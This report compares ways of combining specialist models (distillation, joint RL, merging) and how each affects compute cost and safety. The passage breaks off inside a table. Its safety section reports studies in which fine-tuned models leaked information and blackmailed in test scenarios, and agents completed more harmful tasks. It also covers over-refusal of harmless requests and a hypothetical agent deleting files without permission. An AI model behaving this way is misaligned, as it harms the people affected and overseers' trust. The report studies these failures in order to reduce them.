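Reflection AI built Beam by combining two specialists. It trained an agentic specialist on reasoning, coding and tool use, and an alignment specialist on conversation, helpfulness and safety. To combine them, it first trained a student model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on both specialists' training data and on transcripts they had produced. With SFT alone, the student came close to both specialists' performance but did not fully match it.

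Distillation then used 4,096 student rollouts per step, with the specialists' probabilities as the only reward. It compared the student's and specialists' probabilities across the whole vocabulary. To save bandwidth, the system sent each specialist's final internal vector for every token, and the trainer rebuilt the probabilities from it. This took about as long as scoring only the sampled tokens, so the network load that deterred the Intern-S2-Preview team may be avoidable.

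For each rollout, the system drew one specialist at random, with probabilities that depended on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Agentic specialist | Alignment specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, coding, search, reasoning-only tool use | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following, long documents, questions about supplied text | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation, admitting ignorance, model identity, safety | 0% | 100% |

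The student recovered most of what the specialists could do. The next table gives some of the results. A dash means the comparison doesn't include a specialist.

| Benchmark | Agentic specialist | Alignment specialist | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
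| τ³ Banking (customer service) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, with a penalty for errors) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student beat every specialist listed on 11 of the 15 benchmarks in the full comparison. Its largest loss was 3.2 points, on DeepSWE. Reflection AI needed two specialists because the agentic one was far worse than the other at long documents and at admitting ignorance, as the two rows with scores for both show. The gains can't all come from distillation, because the student also had SFT on both sets of data.

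A student could match both specialists on their own benchmarks and still behave like two separate models. Reflection AI calls this "split-braining", where the student uses one specialist's behavior only when a prompt resembles that specialist's training prompts. To test for it, the company hid hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. It found no significant drop in reasoning, so the reasoning skill carried over into chat.

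The transfer seems weaker in the other direction. While building the test, Reflection AI found that models sometimes ignored small changes to a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger conversational cues before they showed the alignment specialist's behaviour. It concluded that some agentic habits were deeply ingrained. The office agent could fail in the same way by asking permission in a chat but not in a terminal. Good reasoning in conversational prompts is not evidence against that failure, so a direct test would put situations that call for restraint inside ordinary coding tasks.

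### Routing probabilities are weights

For mixed tool use, Beam's expected loss is

0.6 × KL(student ‖ agentic) + 0.4 × KL(student ‖ alignment)

This is a weighted sum, with routing probabilities as the weights. For a given text so far, the student that minimises it gives each token a probability proportional to

agentic(token)^0.6 × alignment(token)^0.4

Suppose the agentic specialist would delete the folder with probability 0.9 and the alignment specialist with probability 0.001. The best student then deletes it with probability 0.19. A weighted average would give 0.54, so reverse KL gives extra influence to a specialist that assigns an action a probability near zero. But 19% is still far above any reasonable limit on unpermitted deletions, and the developer can't work out that rate from the 60/40 split alone.

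When a task is routed to only one specialist, the other has no direct influence on it. Beam sends safety prompts only to the alignment specialist and coding tasks only to the agentic one. If the office agent followed the same rule, only the agentic specialist would score a deletion during a coding session, so it would need to have learned restraint too. *MOPD-Router* (2026), which calls routing by domain label reliable but coarse, proposes weighting all the specialists separately at each token. In principle, this could give the file-safety specialist more influence at the moment of deletion than in the rest of the session.

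### A fifth of the prompts, a hundredth of the training

The share of prompts from each domain is another weight, but it can differ greatly from the domain's share of the tokens in the loss. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following from one SFT model with 3 billion parameters, then distilled them into a single student. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens and the others about 10,500. Raising its share of the tokens to a third by adding prompts would take about 34 times as many prompts. Beam's distillation loss also averages over tokens, so short refusals count for much less than long coding rollouts.

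Gao and colleagues first checked whether the specialists were giving contradictory advice. They had all three score the same tokens, and found that the highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of them. Leaving the most disputed tokens out of the loss made the student slightly worse. They concluded that conflict between specialists was probably not the main problem, and made three changes to the weighting:

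- They weighted each domain's tokens so that every domain had a third of the total. An instruction-following token then counted about 48 times as much as a mathematics token.
- They gave more weight to domains where the student was still far from its specialist, as measured by the average size of the per-token advantage.
- When one batch of rollouts served for four updates, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each update, so that the advantages didn't refer to an outdated student.

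The direction of the gap rule matters. Gao and colleagues also tried giving more weight to domains with smaller advantages, which resembles normalising each reward by its spread. As the student approached the instruction-following specialist, the weight on that domain more than tripled. The extra weight made the student converge faster there, which raised the weight further, and training collapsed at step 74.

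The table compares the results with weight merging. "Recovered" is the share of the specialists' improvement over the SFT model that a single model kept.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SFT model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 | 0% |
| Merge, plain average | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 | 32.9% |
| Merge, scaled sum | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 | 71.7% |
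| Distillation, no corrections | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 | 35.6% |
| Distillation, all corrections | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 | 83.4% |
| The right specialist for each prompt | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 | 100% |

The corrections account for only part of the rise from 35.6% to 83.4% recovered. Gao and colleagues also switched to larger batches of rollouts, which alone raised the uncorrected student's average to 29.28, or 54% recovered. The three corrections added the remaining two points to the average. With them, the student beat the scaled sum, which needed no distillation, by only 0.78 points.

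### Merging first, then distilling

Chang and colleagues combined merging with distillation. They trained five specialists from one 30-billion-parameter model, one each for science and mathematics, questions about images, documents, computer screens, and physical space. They then merged the specialists with equal weights and used the merged model as the student. Before distillation, it scored 67.6, compared with 58.1 for the original model. After 50 distillation updates it scored 69.8, whereas the original model needed 200 updates to reach 67.7. Picking the best specialist for each domain would give 70.9.

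When training started from the merged model, the weighting hardly mattered. Equal prompt shares scored 69.8, and three more complicated schemes scored between 69.5 and 69.8. In a copy of the *Open-MOPD* recipe, its corrections lowered the score from 69.0 to 68.5. This conflicts with the results of Gao and colleagues.

One explanation is that a merged student is already close to every specialist, so it has little left to learn in a domain with few tokens. This can't be the full explanation, because equal prompt shares also did at least as well as two of the alternatives when the student started from the original model. But these alternatives changed the number of prompts, not the weight of each token, so they didn't test the main correction in *Open-MOPD*. A developer with very short safety answers and very long coding rollouts should still check the token shares.

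### How many specialists?

The Intern-S2-Preview team used two specialists, one for reasoning and one for agentic tasks. It trained them separately because joint RL on such different tasks can cause conflicts and make poor use of each domain's training signal. It decided against more specialists because each needs its own RL run and infrastructure, and a preliminary evaluation suggested that many narrow specialists would add little. That judgement was about one model, and the Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 teams chose to use many more specialists.

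Using fewer specialists also means more joint training. The Intern-S2-Preview team trained its reasoning specialist on a mixture of scientific and general tasks in one RL run, so the team still had to balance those objectives. The team then had to set a weight for each of the two domains in the distillation loss.

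## How do the routes compare in results, compute and time?

In two controlled studies, joint RL matched the average scores of separately trained specialists with roughly half to two thirds of the compute. Specialists can still be ready sooner if the developer has enough processors to train them at the same time. Changing the weights or adding an objective later also takes less compute with specialists. The usual unit of compute is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor running for one hour.

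### Two controlled studies

The experiments in *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained it with SFT on 14 million examples, then with GRPO on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. For one route, they trained five specialists for 400 steps each and distilled them into one student. For the other, they trained one model jointly on a mix of the same five datasets for 1,000 steps.

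The specialists took 15,779 GPU-hours and the distillation 1,452, for a total of 17,230. The joint run took 10,051, or 58.3% of that total. The table gives one benchmark per domain and the average over all nine.

| Benchmark | After SFT | Specialist in that domain | Joint RL | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
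| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Average of nine | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 |

The 0.4-point difference between the joint model and the distilled student is weak evidence that either is better, since the researchers ran five of the nine benchmarks only once. Merging the specialists' parameters with TIES produced a model that scored 61.0, so distillation used 1,452 GPU-hours to gain a further 0.6 points.

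The joint model had one large weakness that these benchmarks don't measure. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer, and asked whether the reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The joint model scored 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the SFT model, 82.3 for the merged model and 81.0 for the distilled student. On instruction-following prompts, the joint model scored only 27.5. This comes from one joint run and one wording of the question, but it suggests that task scores alone are not enough to choose a route.

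In *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the routes on the same five domains with two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. They trained each specialist for 300 steps, the joint model for 800 and the distilled student for 300. They also merged the specialists with a scaled sum (λ = 0.6).

| Model | 4B average | 4B AIME 2026 | 4B IFBench | 8B average | 8B AIME 2026 | 8B IFBench |
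|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.0 | 53.1 | 30.3 | 42.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 |
| Specialist in each domain | 63.9 | 58.4 | 49.0 | 53.8 | 39.9 | 42.8 |
| Merged | 63.7 | 61.6 | 41.0 | 53.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 |
| Joint RL | 62.3 | 59.0 | 39.8 | 54.6 | 47.2 | 37.9 |
| Distilled student | 63.3 | 57.5 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 | 42.8 |

The average scores of the three single models differ by at most 1.4 points at either size, but differences on individual benchmarks can be larger. On AIME 2025, the 8B joint model scored 8.6 points higher than the distilled student (45.7 versus 37.1). Joint training also had the lowest average at 4B and the highest at 8B, so neither study supports a general ranking of the routes.

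None of the routes clearly widened the range of problems the model could solve. When Wu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the 4B model before RL did about as well as all three trained models. RL mainly made the first attempt more likely to be correct.

### Why joint training lost on instructions and won on mathematics

Instruction following made up 19% of the joint data, so the joint model was trained on about 19,500 instruction prompts, about half the specialist's 38,400. The 4B joint model also achieved about half the specialist's gain on IFBench (9.5 points compared with 18.7), while the 8B joint model achieved 71% of the gain.

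Training on the other domains did little to make up the difference. At 4B, training on mathematics, science or code alone raised the IFBench score by at most half a point, and training on agent tasks slightly lowered it. When Wu and colleagues plotted progress against the number of instruction prompts, the joint model's curve closely followed the specialist's. A larger share of instruction prompts in the data would therefore probably have improved the joint model's instruction following but somewhat weakened its results in the other domains.

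Training on other subjects improved mathematics scores. At 8B, training on science alone raised the AIME 2026 score from 14.6 to 19.1, and training on code raised it to 16.2. The joint model beat the mathematics specialist by 7.3 points on that test with only 25,800 mathematics prompts, a third fewer than the specialist used. But at 4B its lead was only 0.6 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the starting model.

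The specialists' parameter changes showed the same grouping. In a middle layer of the 8B model, the cosine similarity between the mathematics and science changes was 0.051. For every pair that included instruction following or agent tasks, it was at most 0.0023 in absolute value. All these changes are nearly at right angles to each other, so the similarities are more useful as a clue to which domains might help each other than as a measure of how much.

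A small share of the training data doesn't always lead to a low score. In *To Mix or To Merge*, instruction following also made up 19% of the joint data, but the joint model beat the specialist on IFBench by 1.7 points. That specialist trained for longer, on about 51,000 prompts, and more prompts may have stopped helping it.

### Where the saving comes from

*Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison of resource use, based on a 27-billion-parameter model and three kinds of agent task: code repair, terminal work and office work. Its results are in the table with the others.

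| Comparison | Joint RL, GPU-hours | All specialists | Distillation | Joint ÷ specialists | Joint ÷ specialists and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | 10,051 | 15,779 | 1,452 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | 3,042 | 5,220 | 741 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 3,138 | 4,670 | 899 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 27B | 12,572 | 13,091 | – | 0.96 | – |

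Training the five specialists and then distilling them took 1.14 times as much compute as training the specialists alone at 4B, and 1.19 times as much at 8B. Merging added almost no compute.

In the first three rows, joint training used less compute because it ran for fewer steps. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint run had 1,000 steps and the specialists had 2,000 in total. For Wu and colleagues, joint training had 800 steps and the specialists had 1,500 in total. Each joint step used 9% to 27% more compute than the average specialist step. If the 4B joint run had also lasted 1,500 steps, it would have used about 5,700 GPU-hours, more than the five specialists combined.

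Joint training used more compute per step partly because its data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which take a lot of compute to train on. Adjusting for the data mix removes nearly all the difference in the 4B run by Wu and colleagues, but leaves about 20% unexplained in the other two. Waiting for slow rollouts could explain that, as could answers that grew longer during the longer joint runs.

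The case for joint training therefore depends on whether it needs fewer steps. *To Mix or To Merge* tested this by stopping each specialist at 200 steps, for a total of 1,000, the same as the joint run. The combined specialists averaged 57.0, 4.15 points below the joint model. However, the two approaches used different amounts of compute. If the specialists' steps all took about the same GPU time, the shortened runs used roughly 7,900 GPU-hours before merging, about a fifth less than the joint run.

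*Maco-RL* compares joint and specialist training with more closely matched compute. The joint model averaged 68.4 over three benchmarks and the specialists averaged 64.3, for nearly equal GPU-hours. The comparison favoured the specialists in one way, because Zhang and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each specialist but a single checkpoint of the joint model for all three benchmarks. Both totals include 3,993 GPU-hours for testing beforehand how hard the tasks were, which is almost a third of the joint model's total. Reports of training runs can easily leave out this compute.

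Other experiments have been less favourable to joint training. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four domains. Joint training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code.

### What would sequential training cost?

Neither *To Mix or To Merge* nor the study by Wu and colleagues trained a model in sequential stages, and neither trained on safety. The 58% figure compares joint training with training separate specialists. It doesn't show that joint training takes less compute than training in stages, or that the resulting model would still refuse harmful requests or ask before deleting files.

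Direct measurements of the GPU-hours that sequential training needs are hard to find. Cai and colleagues came closest by giving sequential and joint RL the same number of optimisation steps. Both fell short of the specialists in mathematics and chat. Equal steps don't guarantee equal compute, because a step takes more compute when the answers are long.

As a rough estimate, if each stage took as much compute as training the matching specialist, five stages at 4B would take 5,220 GPU-hours, with no distillation afterwards. Skills that carry over could shorten later stages, while repairing forgotten skills would add GPU-hours.

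Finding a good order can take far more compute than training in that order. Yang and colleagues tested every order of three domains in *When Domains Interact*. This takes at least 15 training stages, even if orders that begin the same way share their early stages. With the same sharing, testing all 120 orders of five domains would take 325 stages, or about 339,000 GPU-hours if each stage used 1,044, the average for a 4B specialist.

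### GPU-hours and elapsed time

A route that uses more GPU-hours can still finish first, because specialists can train at the same time on different machines, while each sequential stage has to wait for the one before. Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on 32 GPUs. The next table illustrates this with their GPU-hours for the 4B model, assuming that every run uses 32 GPUs and that a stage takes as many GPU-hours as the matching specialist.

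| Route | GPU-hours | Days with 32 GPUs | Days with 160 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint RL | 3,042 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Specialists, then distillation | 5,961 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Five sequential stages | 5,220 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

With 160 GPUs, the specialists can all train at once, so this route takes 80 hours, 57 for the slowest specialist (mathematics) and 23 for distillation. A developer could also give a joint run or a stage more than 32 GPUs. But extra GPUs can't shorten a single slow rollout, so doubling them often cuts the time by less than half.

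Slow rollouts can seriously delay agent training. In Beam's main RL run, half the rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five used at least one rollout that had taken over six hours. If training waited for every rollout in a batch, most of the processors would often be idle.

One response is to train on different kinds of task separately. Yang and colleagues gave this as one reason for the stages in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. Answers could reach 118,000 tokens in the programming stage but only 16,000 in the human-preference stage, and checking one batch of programs took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores. In a mixed batch, short conversational answers would have to wait for the programs to be generated and checked.

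The other response is asynchronous training, in which the trainer updates the model on finished rollouts while others are still running. Reflection AI did this for Beam. The disadvantage is that the data comes from slightly outdated versions of the model, on average five updates behind.

Asynchronous training can also change the objectives' weights unintentionally. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent for phones and desktop computers, reports that rollout times differed about tenfold between domains and that the faster domain dominates the mix if it is not controlled. Training also discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, so a domain's influence depends on its speed multiplied by the share of its groups that are kept. Suppose the office agent completes 100 groups of travel rollouts an hour, of which 20% are kept, and 10 groups of coding rollouts, of which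 60% are kept. Training then uses 20 travel groups for every 6 coding groups, so travel makes up 77% of the data.

*MintAct* fixes each domain's share of the batch and pauses the faster domain when it gets too far ahead. If the slower domain is still behind after a set time, the faster one fills the gap. *Maco-RL* instead gives slow tasks more capacity. In its second round of training, building software features and office work each supplied a quarter of every batch, but building features had seven times as many rollout slots. Tasks that supply the same amount of data can therefore need very different amounts of compute.

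When Zhang and colleagues alternated between single-task batches, which could avoid the waiting, the model began to misuse its tools and its reward for office work fell to zero by step 25, while training on mixed batches remained stable. They suggest that three updates on other tasks had moved the model too far from the version that produced the waiting office rollouts.

Reflection AI's full-scale RL campaign for Beam used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, with up to 8,576 producing rollouts and 1,920 updating the model. Running continuously, they would have used about 7 million GPU-hours, roughly 700 times as many as the joint run in *To Mix or To Merge*. Repeating the campaign with different objective weights would take another month.

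Reflection AI trained even Beam's agentic specialist partly in stages. For about a quarter of the run, it used only mathematics, science and competitive programming, and for the next 13% only software engineering. Scores in the omitted domains held steady in both phases. This is encouraging for sequential training, although the model trained on a broader mix before and after these phases.

### The price of searching for weights

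Published compute and time figures usually cover only the final run, not the search for its settings. Wu and colleagues, for example, took their data shares from *To Mix or To Merge*. A developer with new objectives would have to find new shares, perhaps more than once. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes joint RL in several stages that each use an adjusted mix of reasoning, coding, agent and general data.

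If a developer fixes one objective's weight and tries five values for each of three others, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. At 3,042 GPU-hours per joint run, testing them all takes 380,250 GPU-hours, or about 16 months on 32 GPUs. The table compares this with searches that use less compute. These totals are illustrations based on the 4B compute figures, not measurements.

| Search | GPU-hours |
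|---|---|
| 125 full joint runs | 380,250 |
| Five specialists, then 125 distillations | 97,845 |
| 125 joint runs of 100 steps, then the best five in full | 62,741 |
| 13 full joint runs, changing one weight at a time | 39,546 |
| Five specialists, then 125 merges | 5,220, plus testing |

Each shortcut can miss the best weights. Changing one weight at a time misses combinations that work well only together. Short runs favour objectives the model learns quickly, such as brevity. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the joint model trailed the specialists and the distilled student at step 300 but caught up later, so an early comparison would have undervalued it. Distillation is easier to judge early, because the distilled student had made at least 70% of its total gain by step 100.

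Results from small models can also be misleading, as the change in ranking between 4B and 8B suggests, though the 4B model was also a newer version. Small models may not save much compute either. The 8B joint run used only 3% more than the 4B joint run, and the 8B specialists used less than the 4B ones. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, produced specialists within 1.4 points of fully trained ones. But it reduced memory use more than training time, because generating the rollouts took most of each step.

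Once the specialists exist, searching by merging takes by far the least compute, since each new combination needs only minutes of arithmetic before testing. But the testing has to cover more than accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised the scale of the 8B merge from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy improved, but the average answer grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. At the highest scale, about 66% of answers contained a reasoning trace even though the researchers had switched reasoning off.

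Even 13 full runs are not feasible for a model as large as Beam. Reflection AI did use a grid search for a smaller decision, the data mix in an earlier stage that taught Beam to handle long documents. More long documents improved scores on long-document tests but lowered scores on other tests. Reflection AI chose a mix of 50% natural long documents, 15% synthetic examples and 35% material from earlier training. For RL, a developer at this scale has to rely on small experiments and on forecasts from the starting model.

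### The price of adding an objective

If the developer later wants a sixth objective, repeating the 4B joint run would take at least 3,042 GPU-hours, and more if the extra data made the run longer. A developer who had kept the five specialists would need to train one more, which takes 1,044 GPU-hours on average, and repeat the distillation, which takes about 741. The total is about 1,785 GPU-hours, or 59% of the 3,042 for the joint run.

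The actual saving depends on the new objective. The instruction specialist cost only 412 GPU-hours while the mathematics specialist cost 1,824, so the total could range from about 1,150 to 2,570. The first model also costs about 2,900 GPU-hours more to build with specialists. At average prices, the developer recovers that difference with the third added objective:

- with joint training, four runs cost 12,168 GPU-hours;
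- with specialists, the original model and three additions cost 11,316.

This assumes the starting model stays the same. If the developer moves to a new one, they have to retrain all the specialists.

A joint model can sometimes learn a new task without being retrained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-27B on code repair, terminal work and office work, then continued training it on new examples of those three tasks and on a fourth, feature development. For the coding and terminal tasks, they set aside 20% of the sampling for replay of earlier tasks. The feature-development score had fallen from 37.9 to 28.6 during the first round, when the model wasn't training on that task, and recovered to 39.9 in the second. Scores also rose on all four benchmarks for the original tasks. The new examples probably account for some of that improvement, so the result doesn't show how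 well replay alone would have protected the earlier skills.

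## What happens to safety when it is trained first, last or alongside the tasks?

When safety is trained first, later training on tasks tends to weaken it, even if the tasks are harmless. Training safety last can make the model less capable and cause it to refuse harmless requests. Training safety alongside the tasks can limit these problems, but the developer still has to choose how much safety data to use and how to balance harmful requests with harmless ones. None of the experiments below tests all three approaches on the same model, so the comparison relies on studies with different models and tests.

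In most of these studies, safety means refusing harmful requests. A model fails through harmful compliance, which is doing what a harmful request asks, or through over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so a study needs both rates to show that a model is safe and still useful. Chat tests judge what the model writes, while action tests check what an agent does with a browser or a terminal. The results can differ. For example, the office agent could explain in chat why it shouldn't delete a client's records and still delete them during a coding session.

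### Safety first, then harmless tasks

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models that normally refused harmful requests, and found that even ordinary, harmless training data made the models comply more often. They tested the models only in chat, so their results don't show whether the same happens to agents.

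Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models' actions in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained models with SFT on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them harmless and harmful tasks. The table shows the web results before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
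| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

After fine-tuning, all three models completed many more harmful tasks, but only Llama refused fewer. GLM and Qwen had hardly refused anything before fine-tuning. They had mostly failed at both harmful and harmless tasks, and the training made them more competent at both. Even for Llama, the completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 38 points while the refusal rate fell by 24, so at least 14 points of the increase came from tasks that the original model had neither refused nor completed.

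In coding, all five models that Hahm and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%. The share of harmful tasks completed rose by 9 to 28 percentage points.

The two causes need different remedies. If fine-tuning weakens existing refusals, a developer can try to protect them. If the model never refused harmful web tasks, it has no refusals to protect and needs safety training on web tasks.

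Some of the lost refusals are easy to bring back. All of Llama's refusals in the web test had begun with "I cannot". When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to start its answers with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its completion rate on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They then searched automatically for opening phrases that worked better on both harmful and harmless tasks. The best phrases increased refusals by an average of 68.3% on web tasks and 44.6% on coding tasks, and reduced performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%. So the fine-tuned models could still recognise many harmful requests but no longer refused them by default.

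Safety also erodes in larger models. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on harmless tool-use transcripts raised its rate of information leaks and blackmail in test scenarios to 15.5%. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in other tests, so the damage was limited to particular settings.

Training a model to reason can harm safety just as much. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with three reasoning models that other teams had built from it. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions, and the reasoning models to 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. These were chat tests, and the comparison did not include over-refusal. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a study of 32 models, also concludes that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety.

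### Safety from pretraining

One response is to start safety training much earlier. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was pretrained on web text that its developers had rewritten. They rephrased moderately unsafe pages as safe ones, and turned the most unsafe pages into educational articles or into dialogues that end in a refusal.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. Both had the same safety training after pretraining, then one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics. The fine-tuning raised SafeLM's harmful compliance from 0.2% to 0.8% and SmolLM2's from 2.6% to 14.2%.

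But SafeLM was a much weaker model. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 21.1% on a test of common sense, where guessing gives 20%. A model this weak may also be bad at writing harmful answers, so its low rate may not come entirely from safety training.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried to pass on SafeLM's safety without its weaknesses. They used on-policy distillation, with SafeLM as the teacher and its safety texts as prompts. The loss gave a weight of 0.7 to matching SafeLM and 0.3 to ordinary instruction examples. In the table, harmful compliance is an average over four sets of harmful requests, and ability over four tests.

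| Model | Harmful compliance before mathematics | After mathematics | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, distilled from a model with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1 |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's own texts | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation from SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |

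All five models looked safe before the mathematics training, so tests run only at that point would have given a developer little reason to prefer one. The third and fourth rows suggest that the lasting benefit required both a teacher with safe pretraining and feedback on the student's own text. The distilled student also kept its ability, so a loss of ability can't explain why it stayed safer.

The benefit was smaller for larger models from another family. After the mathematics training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the version with ordinary safety training. The method did better on a model that handles images. Fine-tuning that model on science questions raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 8.8%, compared with a rise from 0% to 33.3% for the version with ordinary safety training.

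These were chat tests that didn't measure over-refusal, and the later training was short. A long RL run on agent tasks would change the model much more, and Shang and colleagues didn't test whether the model would keep its inherited safety after one.

### Safety last and the alignment tax

If later training erodes safety, a developer can put safety last, but the model may then lose some of its other abilities. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in OpenAI's InstructGPT. RL from human feedback made the model's answers more useful to people but lowered its scores on some public tests, such as question answering and translation. The paper calls this loss an alignment tax, an idea that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to Askell and colleagues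 (2021).

Their remedy was to add a third term to the usual reward and KL penalty:

average reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well, so each update includes a gradient from the pretraining data. This form of replay greatly reduced the losses but didn't remove all of them. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later compared several remedies and found weight merging worked best, though a small loss remained.

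The same cost reappeared in reasoning models, where researchers now call it the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after)

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of training safety last by giving a reasoning model, s1.1-32B, a final stage of SFT with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions. The answers came from either DirectRefusal, where every example had the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, or SafeChain, where the reasoning was long and varied.

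| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

A final stage of safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. This stage took ten minutes on eight processors, so even brief training at the end can undo a skill that took far longer to teach.

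This is close to a worst case for putting safety last. Neither set included mathematics problems or harmless requests, so the training did not reinforce careful reasoning or helpful answers. DirectRefusal also taught the model to think briefly, whatever the question, which alone may have caused much of the drop in accuracy. SafeChain's smaller drop fits that explanation, but SafeChain also left the model much less safe than DirectRefusal did. On another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by eight points without reducing harmful answers.

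Huang and colleagues didn't report over-refusal. The DirectRefusal model was trained on 1,000 refusals and no harmless requests, so it may well have refused many harmless requests too.

Developers of real models seem aware of the risk. The Microsoft AI team finished MAI-Thinking-1 with a light round of RL on safety, over-refusal and style, but included some science and coding data to preserve reasoning. Wang and colleagues assume in *ACLArena* that a final safety stage follows all the task stages, but they did not run one, so their results don't show how it would affect the skills that survived the earlier stages.

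### Can self-distillation remove the tax?

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that part of the safety tax comes from training a model to imitate fixed answers. Their method, OPSA, uses on-policy distillation, with a frozen copy of the same model as the teacher. The teacher is given an added instruction, which is to refuse if the request is harmful and to help if it is harmless.

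The student isn't given the instruction but learns to behave as if it were. Where the student's outputs already match the copy's, training hardly changes them. On harmful requests, the two differed mostly in the first ten tokens, where the model starts to comply or refuse.

The method needs an effective instruction. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a trial with three models and three instructions, instructions with higher rates always led to fewer harmful answers after training.

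They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which uses SFT on safe answers the model wrote in advance. The next table gives average rates in percent and the change in ability in points on five mathematics, science and coding tests. Before safety training, every model refused less than 2% of harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | SFT | OPSA | Over-refusal: SFT | OPSA | Change in ability: SFT | OPSA |
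|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
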